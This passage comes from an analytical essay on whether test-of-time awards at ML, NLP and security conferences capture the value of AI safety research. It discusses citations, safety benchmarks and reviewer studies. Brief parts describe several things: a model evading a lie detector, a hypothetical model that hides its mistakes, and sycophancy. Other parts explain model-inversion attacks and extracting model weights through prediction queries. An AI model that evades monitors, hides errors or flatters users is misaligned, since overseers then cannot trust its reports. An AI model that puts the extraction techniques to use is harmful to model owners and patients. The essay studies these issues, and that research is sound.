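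The researchers acknowledged that their contribution was mostly one of scale. They cut the amount of human feedback needed by a factor of about a thousand, which brought the cost of labour (about $36 for five hours at the US minimum wage) close to the cost of computing ($25). One reviewer noted that the paper had little theory and no guarantees, but recommended it for its important problem and well-conducted experiments (NeurIPS, 2017).

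Its influence grew when developers applied the method to language models. In March 2026 it ranked fifteenth in Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026), which combines citations from research papers and patents, according to Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026). That places it in the top 3% of the 679 papers accepted that year.

That may still not be enough. If selectors ranked papers by citations alone and got the same order, the paper would make a shortlist of 18, the size NeurIPS used in 2019, and just make one of 16, as in 2021. It would miss a shortlist of 12, as in 2020, or of eight, as ICML had in 2026. *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, has well over 100,000 citations, while the preferences paper has several thousand. NeurIPS could honour two papers, as it did in 2024, but more than a dozen others would rank ahead of the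 preferences paper on citations for the second award. One of them is likely to be *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, a popular tool for explaining individual predictions.

Other safety papers in the preferences paper's cohort include *Inverse Reward Design* and *Counterfactual Fairness*, both listed in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Events with Videos*. *Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had considered. A robot built this way would be cautious around lava if its designer had only considered grass and paths. *Counterfactual Fairness* calls a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Both papers are less well known outside their own areas than the preferences paper.

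### From adversarial training to language models

The 2028 award offers wider safety research a better chance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Aleksander Madry and colleagues described training as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

minimise over the network's weights: the average of [ max over small changes δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

For each image, the attacker takes many small steps to find the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The defender then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step, which a network can learn to resist while remaining vulnerable to stronger attacks. By training with many steps, Madry and colleagues kept accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried at about 89% on handwritten digits, but only about 46% on small colour photographs.

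Adversarial training proved unusually durable. A few months later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, examined nine defences from the same ICLR conference. Seven of them worked mainly by hiding the information an attacker needs to calculate each step. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, but adversarial training held up. Later researchers have used it as their standard point of comparison, which is the kind of record that test-of-time selectors have rewarded.

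InstructGPT probably gives alignment research its best chance. In the 2022 paper, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the preference method to GPT-3. Their stated aim was to align language models with what users intend. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The paper described the training method behind the first ChatGPT, which other developers widely copied. But it will compete with strong papers from the same year, including those that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and FlashAttention, which makes transformers run much faster.

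The 2033 candidate, *Direct Preference Optimization*, by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, simplified the recipe. They started from the usual goal of earning high reward without moving too far from the original model. For that goal, there is a formula that connects the best possible model π to the reward of an answer y:

reward(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_original(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Here β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the original. When we put this into the 2017 preference formula, the constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, leaving only the probabilities that the two models give each answer. Developers can therefore drop the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. This made the method cheap enough for small groups, which should help its citation count.

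### Safety among the best-paper awards

Prizes for new papers give an early view of later test-of-time cohorts. At ICML 2026, safety-related work received three of the nine honours. *The Obfuscation Atlas* received an honourable mention. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the committee found its talk of honesty and deception in models "somewhat anthropomorphic", but thought that it tackled an important problem and offered useful insights for alignment. The committee also valued its combination of experiments and proofs.

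The other two honours went to position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. The chairs praised Ball and Hackemann's warning about censorship for challenging the assumption among researchers that "we are a force for good". The runner-up criticised research on deepfakes for neglecting the people depicted in sexual images without their consent. The two track chairs had read the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically.

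Alignment papers had won such prizes before. *Direct Preference Optimization* was a runner-up for the main paper award at NeurIPS 2023. In 2024, ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues. They had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debate paper will be eligible for ICML's test-of-time award in 2034.

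Wider safety research won recognition earlier. Both best papers at ICML 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients* and *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, were about failures or harms. *Delayed Impact* showed that some fairness rules for lending can leave the group they are meant to help worse off. However, none of the three papers that Kamath and colleagues honoured at ICLR 2026 is about alignment.

These prizes show that selectors have more safety work to choose from and that some of them think highly of it. But the prizes are poor predictors of which papers will last. NeurIPS gave three best-paper awards in 2017, and *Attention Is All You Need* didn't win any of them.

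## Do comparable awards in language processing and computer security honour more work on harm?

Security conferences have recently honoured more work on harm than machine learning conferences have. From 2024 to 2026, two of the leading security conferences, CCS and USENIX Security, honoured at least seven papers, and four of these were about attacks on machine learning or training models privately. The three machine learning conferences chose ten winners in those years, none about harm. In language processing, the difference is smaller and depends heavily on one 2026 award to a study of hate speech.

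That study does not count as wider safety research, because people cause hate speech and machine learning may help to detect it. The comparison with language processing therefore uses the broader category of work on any kind of harm.

### A study of hate speech on Twitter

In 2016 social media companies still relied largely on people to review suspected hate speech, and definitions of it varied. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) proposed criteria for identifying hate speech, used them to label thousands of tweets, and tested which features of a tweet help a program recognise it.

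They first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms that people use about minorities. This led them to further search terms, such as the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Over two months they collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them:

| Label | Tweets | Share | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist | 3,383 | 20% | 613 |
| Racist | 1,972 | 12% | 9 |
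| Neither | 11,559 | 68% | 614 |

A tweet counted as offensive if it met any of eleven criteria, such as using a slur, negatively stereotyping a minority or defending xenophobia. An outside reviewer, a 25-year-old female gender studies student, then checked the labels. Agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about sexism, and the reviewer nearly always thought the tweet harmless. One tweet told a contestant called Kat that everyone else had fought hard too. Waseem and Hovy called it sexist for singling out a woman, but the reviewer saw only a remark about hard work.

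Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. They trained it on nine tenths of the tweets and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the classifier flagged.

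| Features | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 64.58 |
| Sequences of up to four characters | 73.89 |
| Character sequences and the user's gender | 73.93 |
| Character sequences, gender and location | 73.62 |

Character sequences did better because fragments recur more often than whole words. "Sexist" and "#notsexist" share the fragment "xist", which was the strongest sign of sexism. Waseem and Hovy had expected information about users to help, but gender made no significant difference and location made the results slightly worse. They could identify the gender of only about half the users, so the test of gender was weak.

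A more serious problem with the data is that nine people wrote all the racist tweets, about 219 each, so a program could score well by learning the habits of those nine. The strongest signs of racism were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim", words that anyone discussing Islam needs. The collection includes a tweet arguing against a ban on Muslims. A moderation system that relied on such words could remove posts by the people it was supposed to protect. Waseem and Hovy wrote that detecting hate speech was far from solved. They released the labels and the tweets' identification numbers, and this dataset has probably mattered more to later researchers than the classifier.

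### The 2026 ACL award

The paper appeared in a student workshop at NAACL, the North American conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which is the main society for research on language processing. Workshop papers are ineligible at the three machine learning conferences, but ACL's *Call for Nominations for the 2026 Test-of-Time (ToT) Paper Awards* (2026) explicitly included them. Anyone could nominate papers, including their own. The call defined lasting impact as impact within a subarea, across subareas or beyond the research community, and it mentioned "resources of enduring value", which would cover a dataset.

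ACL's standing rule, *Test-of-Time Papers Award*, covers papers from exactly 10 and 25 years earlier and allows at most two winners from each of those years. A nomination committee of at least six people selects the winners. Its members may include journal editors, ACL fellows and people who chaired conferences in the relevant years, and under the rule ACL should consider diversity when appointing them.

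The 2026 committee had eleven members and exceeded the limit. ACL (2026) named three papers from 2016 and one from 2001, which kept the total at the permitted four. Besides the hate speech study, these were:

- Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch's paper on splitting rare words into smaller units, so that a translation program can handle words it has never seen. Most language models now divide text in a similar way.
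- Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues' SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions that test whether a program has understood a passage.
- John Hale's 2001 paper on using a probabilistic parser, a program that works out the structure of sentences, as a model of how people read.

ACL gave no reasons for the individual choices. The three 2016 papers are listed in alphabetical order of the meetings where they appeared (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL), so the hate speech study's position as third doesn't necessarily mean that it would have missed out under the usual limit of two.

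The only similar earlier winner was *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, a 2011 paper by Myle Ott and colleagues on detecting fake reviews, which ACL honoured in 2021. Two of the 14 ten-year-old papers ACL has honoured since 2019 (14%) are therefore about harm, compared with two of 24 (8%) at the machine learning conferences. With one fewer paper on harm, ACL's share would be 7%. Neither ACL paper is about harm from machine learning, so ACL's count is zero under the narrower definition.

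### Attacks on machine learning at security conferences

Three of the four recent security winners are about extracting secrets from a trained model. The earliest, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, won at USENIX Security in 2024. Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied a model that predicts a patient's safe dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from genes and ordinary details such as age and weight. An attacker who knows the patient's dose and ordinary details can infer the genes by running the model with each possible genetic variant and seeing which fits best. According to SoS-VO's *CyLab Researchers Win Two 'Test of Time' Awards at USENIX 2024* (2024), the paper started the study of privacy in this area of medicine. Fredrikson and colleagues also found that adding enough random noise to stop the attack could make the recommended doses dangerous.

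Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart extended the attack to face recognition in a paper that won at CCS in 2025. The attack targets a system that takes a photograph and returns its confidence that the picture shows a certain person. The attacker starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise that confidence until a recognisable face appears. Rounding the confidence values makes this much harder, because small changes to the image then don't change the value returned.

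In August 2026 USENIX Security honoured *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a 2016 paper that Ristenpart also co-wrote. Companies often let customers query a model while keeping its parameters secret. For a logistic regression with weights w and a constant b, the confidence p that the system returns for an input x satisfies

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b

The customer knows x and p, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 20 features has 21 unknowns, so 21 suitable queries are enough to copy it exactly. If the system returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker learns only which side of the boundary each input is on and needs many more queries. University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award* (2026) quotes Ristenpart as saying that the problem foreshadowed decisions companies now face in designing chat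 interfaces for their models.

The fourth paper, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, presents a defence and also won a CCS award in 2025. It showed how several organisations, such as hospitals, could train a model together without sharing their records. They exchange only updates to the model, after limiting the size of each update and adding random noise. NUS School of Computing's *Professor Reza Shokri Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award* (2025) credits the paper with inspiring later privacy methods in healthcare and finance, although the university is praising its own professor.

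These awards are recent. ACM SIGSAC's list, *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award*, has 24 winners from 2012 to 2025, of which only the two from 2025 are clearly about machine learning. A 2002 paper on evading intrusion detectors is borderline. USENIX lists 13 winners at its security conference from 2013 to 2025, and only the warfarin paper qualifies. At the end of 2023, the machine learning conferences were ahead on this measure because ICML had already honoured its papers on poisoning and fairness. Ristenpart co-wrote three of the four recent papers, so they are less independent than they look.

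The third conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, honoured five papers in 2026, none about machine learning. They date from 1987 to 2012 and cover subjects such as passwords and malware on Android phones. The symposium's *Test of Time Awards* gives a one-line reason for each choice, each of them about influence, such as "lasting impact on mobile app security research and practice". So even judges who work on preventing harm tend to explain their choices by the papers' influence.

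One security award, given by USENIX in 2013, honoured StackGuard for inventing stack canaries and applying them as "a practical method to mitigate stack smashing attacks". In such an attack, someone overwrites the address of a program's next instruction by giving the program more data than it has room for. StackGuard places a check value, the canary, in front of that address and stops the program if the value changes. Mitigating attacks is close to reducing harm, and none of the machine learning conferences' published reasons for their awards credits a paper with as much.

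### ECML PKDD, a closer comparison

ECML PKDD, the main European conference on machine learning and data mining, resembles ICML in subject and procedure. According to ECML PKDD's *Awards* (2019), it honours the ten-year-old paper "with the highest impact in the field". The award chairs justified that year's choice, a paper on a method for giving items several labels at once, by pointing to its 1,518 citations across two versions.

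Fairness research won an award in September 2020, three years before it won one at ICML. TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020) does not name the conference, but it was almost certainly ECML PKDD, which met that week according to MCML (2020). In the winning paper, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer modified naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as separate evidence, so that its decisions would not depend on a sensitive attribute such as gender. They tried adjusting the probability of a favourable decision, training a separate model for each group and balancing the two, and estimating the decision an unbiased person would have made. The award chairs called the paper "highly-influential" and "visionary", and praised it for anticipating the trend towards fairness in AI.

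ECML PKDD (2023) honoured a paper on estimating the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of a classifier's performance. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), by Battista Biggio and seven colleagues, had appeared at the same conference ten years earlier but did not win. It describes how an attacker can alter a malicious file until a trained classifier accepts it, and it became one of the best-known early papers on attacking machine learning. In 2022, ICML had honoured Biggio's closely related paper on poisoning. The two conferences have similar subjects and rules, so the different outcomes suggest that the year's judges and competing papers matter a good deal.

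The other known winners are a 2011 study of influence on social media, which ECML PKDD honoured in 2021, and a paper on an alternative way to train neural networks, which won in 2025 according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Test of Time Award for Asja Fischer*. One of the five known winners is therefore about harm, a share close to ICML's two in ten.

### Possible explanations

The field's subject is the best-supported explanation for why computer security awards differ. Judges at a security conference compare a paper on stealing models with papers on passwords and malware, not with papers on Adam or batch normalisation. The subject also influences where researchers send their work. The three papers on extracting secrets went to security conferences, so ICML and NeurIPS could not have honoured them. These awards cannot show which effect is larger, because security judges and machine learning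 judges never considered the same paper.

Having several winners a year seems to matter less. It may have helped the hate speech study, and the two machine learning papers that won at CCS in 2025 shared the award with a third paper. However, the warfarin paper was USENIX Security's only winner in 2024, and ICML's two safety papers were each the only winner in their year. NeurIPS in 2024 and ICLR in 2026 chose two papers each, and all four were mainstream work on neural networks.

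The hate speech study could win only because workshop papers were eligible. Eligibility does not explain the other results here, since the study is the only workshop paper among ACL's 14 winners chosen from papers then ten years old, and the security papers came from main conferences. Nor does it guarantee that a paper on harm will win. ACL's *Call for Nominations for the 2025 Test-of-Time (ToT) Paper Awards* (2025) also included workshops, and that year's award for a 2015 paper went to work on machine translation.

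The effect of nominations is harder to assess. Both ACL and USENIX invite them from the research community, so specialists can suggest a paper that a citation ranking might miss. USENIX also considers any paper that is at least ten years old, so specialists can nominate a paper again if it isn't chosen the first time. But ICML's 2023 chairs chose a fairness paper and did not mention outside nominations, while ACL took nominations in 2025 and honoured no work on harm. ACL does not publish the nominations it receives, and the hate speech study is cited so widely that the ACL committee might have considered it without a nomination.

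## Can an award for influence register the value of safety research?

Selectors nearly always write about influence when they explain a test-of-time award, even at security conferences. A paper is influential if later researchers build on it. Its value for safety depends on how much more harm there would have been without it (its counterfactual impact on risk). A paper may therefore be influential for years without making anyone safer, or prevent a serious accident even though few researchers build on it.

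### Influence and counterfactual impact

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a research group publishes a method that makes AI systems better at refusing dangerous requests. Companies adopt it widely, it prevents ten serious incidents a year, and after ten years the paper has 20,000 citations. But a rival group was close behind and would have published the same method six months later. The paper therefore gets credit only for what the method prevented in those six months:

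10 incidents a year × 0.5 years = 5 incidents

Another group discovers that a certain training shortcut teaches models to hide their mistakes. Only three laboratories use the shortcut, and all three drop it after reading the paper. It would have caused one serious incident a year at each of them, and they would have taken four years to find the cause themselves:

3 laboratories × 1 incident a year × 4 years = 12 incidents

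This paper has 60 citations because nobody uses the shortcut, so hardly anyone studies it. The method has more than 300 times as many citations, although it prevented fewer than half as many incidents as the finding did.

Small changes to the story reverse the result. If the rival group had needed fifteen months, the method would have prevented 12.5 incidents, more than the finding did. If the laboratories would have found the problem themselves within a year, the finding would have prevented only three incidents. The citation counts could be the same in all these cases, so nobody could tell from them which case is real.

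A head start can also be worth more than this simple sum if other researchers keep improving the method and each improvement also arrives six months earlier. The total gain is then about six months of benefit at the latest annual rate. If the improved method prevents 30 incidents a year by the end of the decade, the original paper gets credit for about 15 incidents instead of five.

The researchers behind *CausalCite* tried to answer a counterfactual question with citation data. They asked what would have happened to a paper's follow-up studies if the paper had never appeared. For each follow-up study, they looked for up to ten papers from the same year on similar subjects that did not build on the original. They then calculated

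log₁₀(citations of the follow-up) − weighted average of log₁₀(citations of the similar papers)

and added up the results for all the follow-ups. For example, a follow-up with 1,000 citations whose matches have 100 each contributes 3 − 2 = 1. This total had a correlation of 0.64 with winning a test-of-time award, compared with 0.49 for ordinary citation counts. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.) Selectors therefore seem to reward something closer to real influence than a raw count.

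For safety, however, the measure has two gaps. It counts success in citations, so it doesn't include accidents. It also estimates what follow-up studies gained from the paper without considering whether a rival group would soon have published the same idea. The refusal method in the example would score about the same whether rivals were six months or six years behind.

### The traces that safety work leaves

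Citation counts are more misleading for some kinds of work than for others. Methods that also improve products get the most citations. A technique that helps a chatbot follow instructions gets citations from people who build or test chatbots, many of whom have no particular interest in risk. Selectors can tell from the count that the technique is popular, but not how much of its use relates to safety.

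The discovery of a failure can also attract many citations, provided that other people can study it without many resources. Adversarial examples and poisoning attacks met this condition well, because a student with one computer could reproduce the failure, attack another system or propose a defence, and each of these could become a paper. A failure that appears only in a few companies' largest models would be much harder for outsiders to study, however dangerous it was. Perversely, a problem that someone fixes within a month also produces fewer papers than one that nobody can fix for ten years.

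The influence of a warning is harder to detect, since people who heed it avoid the problem it describes. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which found that a model trained against a lie detector can learn to evade the detector, is partly a warning. If developers avoid this kind of training, few researchers will have a reason to write about it. If developers go ahead, the paper may become a standard reference. *Obfuscated Gradients*, which exposed weak defences against adversarial examples, became one because researchers kept proposing defences and had to show that theirs did not have the same flaw.

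Judges sometimes honour a paper for correcting a practice. In a 1996 paper, Jean Carletta urged researchers who label texts to measure their agreement in a way that allows for chance, and many now do. ACL gave the paper a test-of-time award in 2021. *Crystal* (2026) presents a program that labels citations by how much the cited paper mattered to the citing one. By this count, Carletta's paper came fourth with 190 high-impact citations, while another paper from 1996 had 229 and did not win. But people who follow Carletta's advice have to report a number and usually cite its source, whereas a developer who stops doing something has nothing to report.

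Negative results have the same difficulty. Suppose a group publishes a paper showing that a promising way to detect deception does not work, and ten other groups drop their plans to try it. If each would have put two researchers on it for six months, the paper saves ten researcher-years of work. The ten groups then write about other things and have no reason to cite the paper.

A regulator that relies on an evaluation may mention it in guidance or in a letter to a company, but citation databases largely miss such documents. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, acknowledge that citation counts leave out adoption in industry, use in public policy and public awareness. A published benchmark may still collect thousands of citations, because developers report their scores on it whenever they release a model. Those citations are evidence that people use the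 benchmark, but not that it measures danger.

### Measuring safety directly

If citations are a poor guide, selectors could look for measured improvements in safety instead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether the usual benchmarks can measure such improvements. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general capability, such as mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using the weighting that produced the most variation between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then checked how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by capability.

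| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, as judged by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.62 |
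| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks at the top of the table are hardly distinct from tests of capability. A company can raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting such gains as progress on safety. On the last two benchmarks in the table, more capable models tended to do worse.

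A high correlation doesn't make a property irrelevant to safety, since a model that knows more may cause fewer accidents. The method also compares different models, whereas a research paper usually compares one model before and after a change. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence fits its answers. It correlates closely with accuracy across different models (0.96), but it may still be a fair way to compare techniques for improving confidence estimates on a single model.

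The models in that study are now old, but newer work has not produced an agreed measure of safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) covers four benchmarks for AI agents, tested on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. After allowing for general knowledge, the researchers found no link between the three most widely applied safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks, so these scores may be less tied to that kind of capability. But the three benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour, and a program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested.

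*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks, where tests of the same capability tended to rank models alike, but tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often disagreed. The researchers do not take the disagreement as proof of bad design, because a concept such as bias may have several separate parts. A committee that wanted to honour the paper that had made models safest would still have to choose between conflicting scores.

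### What highly cited papers value, and what reviewers see

Selectors who start from citations will mostly read papers like those that Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most-cited papers at NeurIPS and ICML from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted every quality presented as desirable in the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, which totalled more than 3,500 sentences. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

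Few papers discussed social effects. Sixty-eight mentioned no social need, and only 15 gave some justification of how their work would meet one. One paper discussed possible negative consequences, and another mentioned them in passing.

The study can't show whether concern about harm reduces a paper's citations, because it has no comparison group of little-cited papers, which may mention harm just as rarely. The newest papers in the sample are also from 2019, when safety papers were still very rare at these conferences. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to other parts of computer science but leaves the relation between values and citations to future work.

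Selectors can also read the papers and ask specialists, who may see value that citations don't reflect. The best available evidence on how expert opinion relates to citations comes from reviewers' scores for new submissions. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran paper selection for NeurIPS 2014, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

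Seven years later, they compared the scores of all the accepted papers with their citations and found no significant relation. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) and *ReviewGuard* (2026) have since looked at larger samples.

| Study | Papers | Correlation between review scores and citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cortes and Lawrence | 414 accepted at NeurIPS 2014 | 0.05 |
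| Cortes and Lawrence | 680 rejected by NeurIPS 2014 | 0.22 |
| Hoepner and colleagues | 7,801 accepted at NeurIPS, 2021–2023 | 0.09–0.10, depending on the year |
| Hoepner and colleagues | 4,920 accepted at ICLR, 2018–2023 | 0.12–0.19, depending on the year |
| *ReviewGuard* | The 1,000 most-cited of 5,567 accepted papers | 0.18 |

The low figures for accepted papers are partly a statistical effect, because rejection removes most of the low scores and leaves less variation to explain. Reviewers do seem better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones. In 2014 they answered a separate question about a paper's potential impact, and their answers were a slightly better predictor (0.16) than the main score. Their confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor (0.25), perhaps because clear papers make reviewers confident and are also easier to cite.

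Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, measured influence differently, by comparing the work a paper draws on with the work that follows from it. Among ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' scores had practically no relation to how far a paper redirected later research. But Huang counted only citations between ICLR submissions, so the measure leaves out influence elsewhere.

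Some evidence is more favourable to reviewers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the ten papers that human reviewers rated highest in a sample of 126 included five of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance. The sample is small, and an earlier version of the analysis, which used citation counts from another source, found a much weaker relation between ratings and citations.

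Reviewers' mistakes affect the awards directly, because a rejected paper is not eligible for that conference's award. The most-cited paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 received more citations than all but two of the papers accepted that year. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 rejected papers and found that only 61 reached ICML, ICLR or a later NeurIPS, where they could still compete for an award. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,527 ICML 2023 submissions for 16 months. Twenty-two of them received more than 150 citations, and ICML had rejected seven of those. Authors were better judges of their own work, since 17 of the 22 were the first choice of at least one author who had ranked several of their own submissions.

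None of these studies measured safety value, so it's unclear whether reviewers are good at recognising it. The studies suggest that expert opinion and citations provide largely separate information. A committee that starts with a citation ranking removes most of the papers on which its judgement might have differed from the ranking.

### Late recognition and the effect of prizes

A warning about very capable AI systems may seem unimportant until such systems exist, and by then its ten-year date may have passed. Whether this happens often depends on how common late recognition is. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, studied 22 million papers from across the sciences. They drew a straight line from each paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and measured how far the paper fell below that line in between:

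B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores 0. One with no citations in its first four years and ten in its fifth scores 0 + 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 + 0 = 15.

The scores formed a continuous range, with no gap between normal papers and those recognised late. In one extreme case, citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, the technique that Ren and colleagues used to calculate their capability scores, did not rise sharply until around 2002. Among the 1,000 most extreme papers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. An alignment paper could have a similar history if lawyers or economists discovered it long after machine learning researchers had stopped reading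 it.

Earlier research had found late recognition to be rare. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), two studies of about half a million papers from 1980 concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. Delays in recognition could still form a continuous range, with few extreme cases. A ten-year wait is probably long enough for most influential papers, particularly in a field that moves as fast as machine learning. The exceptions matter more for safety research because some of it is deliberately about systems that do not exist yet.

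Awards may also change the influence they are supposed to measure. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, examined 405 prizes and 11,539 topics on which prizewinners had worked. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for ten years but had no prize. Ten years after the prize, the winning topics had 40% more papers and 33% more citations than the matched ones, and had attracted 37% more newcomers.

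Jin and colleagues do not claim that the prizes caused this growth. Judges may foresee which topics will grow quickly, and matching on past growth can't rule that out. Research funding did not explain the difference in the subset of topics where the researchers checked it, those with grants from the US National Institutes of Health. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025), a later study of computer science prizes, relies on earlier work for the claim that prizes make topics grow.

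The growth was greater after prizes for recent work, so a test-of-time award should have a weaker effect than these averages suggest. Even so, ICML's fairness award in 2023 may have drawn some researchers towards fairness. Any resulting good would be a benefit of the award, even if the judges misjudged the paper's value.

### The case that influence and safety value converge

Influence and safety value have diverged in the examples so far, but there are good reasons to expect them to be correlated. A company with millions of users needs safety methods that work, because it loses customers and may face lawsuits or regulators when its models misbehave. Its engineers try the published methods, keep those that help, and cite them when they publish their own results. Adoption under these conditions is a tougher test than a reviewer's opinion. There are also far more safety researchers than there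 used to be, so many more people might read and cite a good safety paper.

The counterfactual objection also applies to every other winner. Someone else would presumably have found an optimiser like Adam or an architecture like AlexNet before long, and nobody expects selectors to discount those papers' influence for that reason. It would be unfair to apply the discount only to safety papers.

Founding a research area is also a contribution, and citations record it well. People can defend a system against an attack only once they know about it. Both safety winners received their awards for founding a research area. Huang found that papers near the start of a growing topic were followed by 7.55 times as much growth in the topic's share of ICLR as papers from the same year in a comparison group. But this figure is partly a result of how the papers were selected, since a paper qualified only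 if its topic's share at least doubled.

A research area can also grow without solving its problem. Ten years of work on adversarial examples produced thousands of papers, but image classifiers still make mistakes that people would not. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* may also have been only a little ahead of other work, because Biggio and colleagues published on evading classifiers in the same year.

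Convergence is most likely where customers notice a failure and the developer loses money as a result. The argument is weaker for rare disasters and for harm to people who aren't customers, and it may not hold at all for faults that users enjoy. Someone who likes being agreed with will not complain about a sycophantic chatbot, so the company has little commercial reason to fix it.

Training from human preferences is a good test because it began as alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. In one respect it supports the argument strongly. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) aimed to make systems do what people intend. Developers adopted the method because it helped with that, and the citations followed, so nobody had to choose between safety and influence.

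It is harder to say how much of that influence counts as safety. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks of human preference largely followed capability, and some of the best models without chat training outscored many chat models on MT-Bench. People prefer competent answers, so a method that gives them what they prefer will also improve competence. A more worrying possibility is that preference training encourages sycophancy, because people may also prefer answers that agree with them. More capable chat models were more sycophantic, but the correlation was almost the same for models without chat training (−0.66), so preference training is not clearly to blame.

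The paper's head start is also uncertain. Its main advance was in scale, so another group might well have managed the same within a year or two. In that case, under the arithmetic of the earlier example, the paper gets credit for one or two years of the method's net effect on risk, which could be negative. Preference training made chatbots popular, and their revenue helped pay for more powerful models. If faster progress increased the danger more than better behaviour reduced it, introducing the method earlier did harm, and the paper's citation count would be just as high. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the same models with and without preference training on failures that users do not notice, and estimate how much the method sped up AI development.

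## What can be inferred from an award, or from the lack of one?

None of the 24 test-of-time winners from 2017 to 2026 is an alignment paper, but unbiased selectors could easily have produced the same record. A short calculation shows how likely that record would be without bias, and a similar one shows how much an award should change our opinion of a single paper.

### The record as a whole

Call a paper a serious candidate if it has a realistic chance of winning. Suppose that alignment papers make up a share s of the serious candidates for each award, and that every serious candidate has the same chance. An award then goes to some other kind of paper with probability 1 − s, and the chance that n awards in a row all do so is

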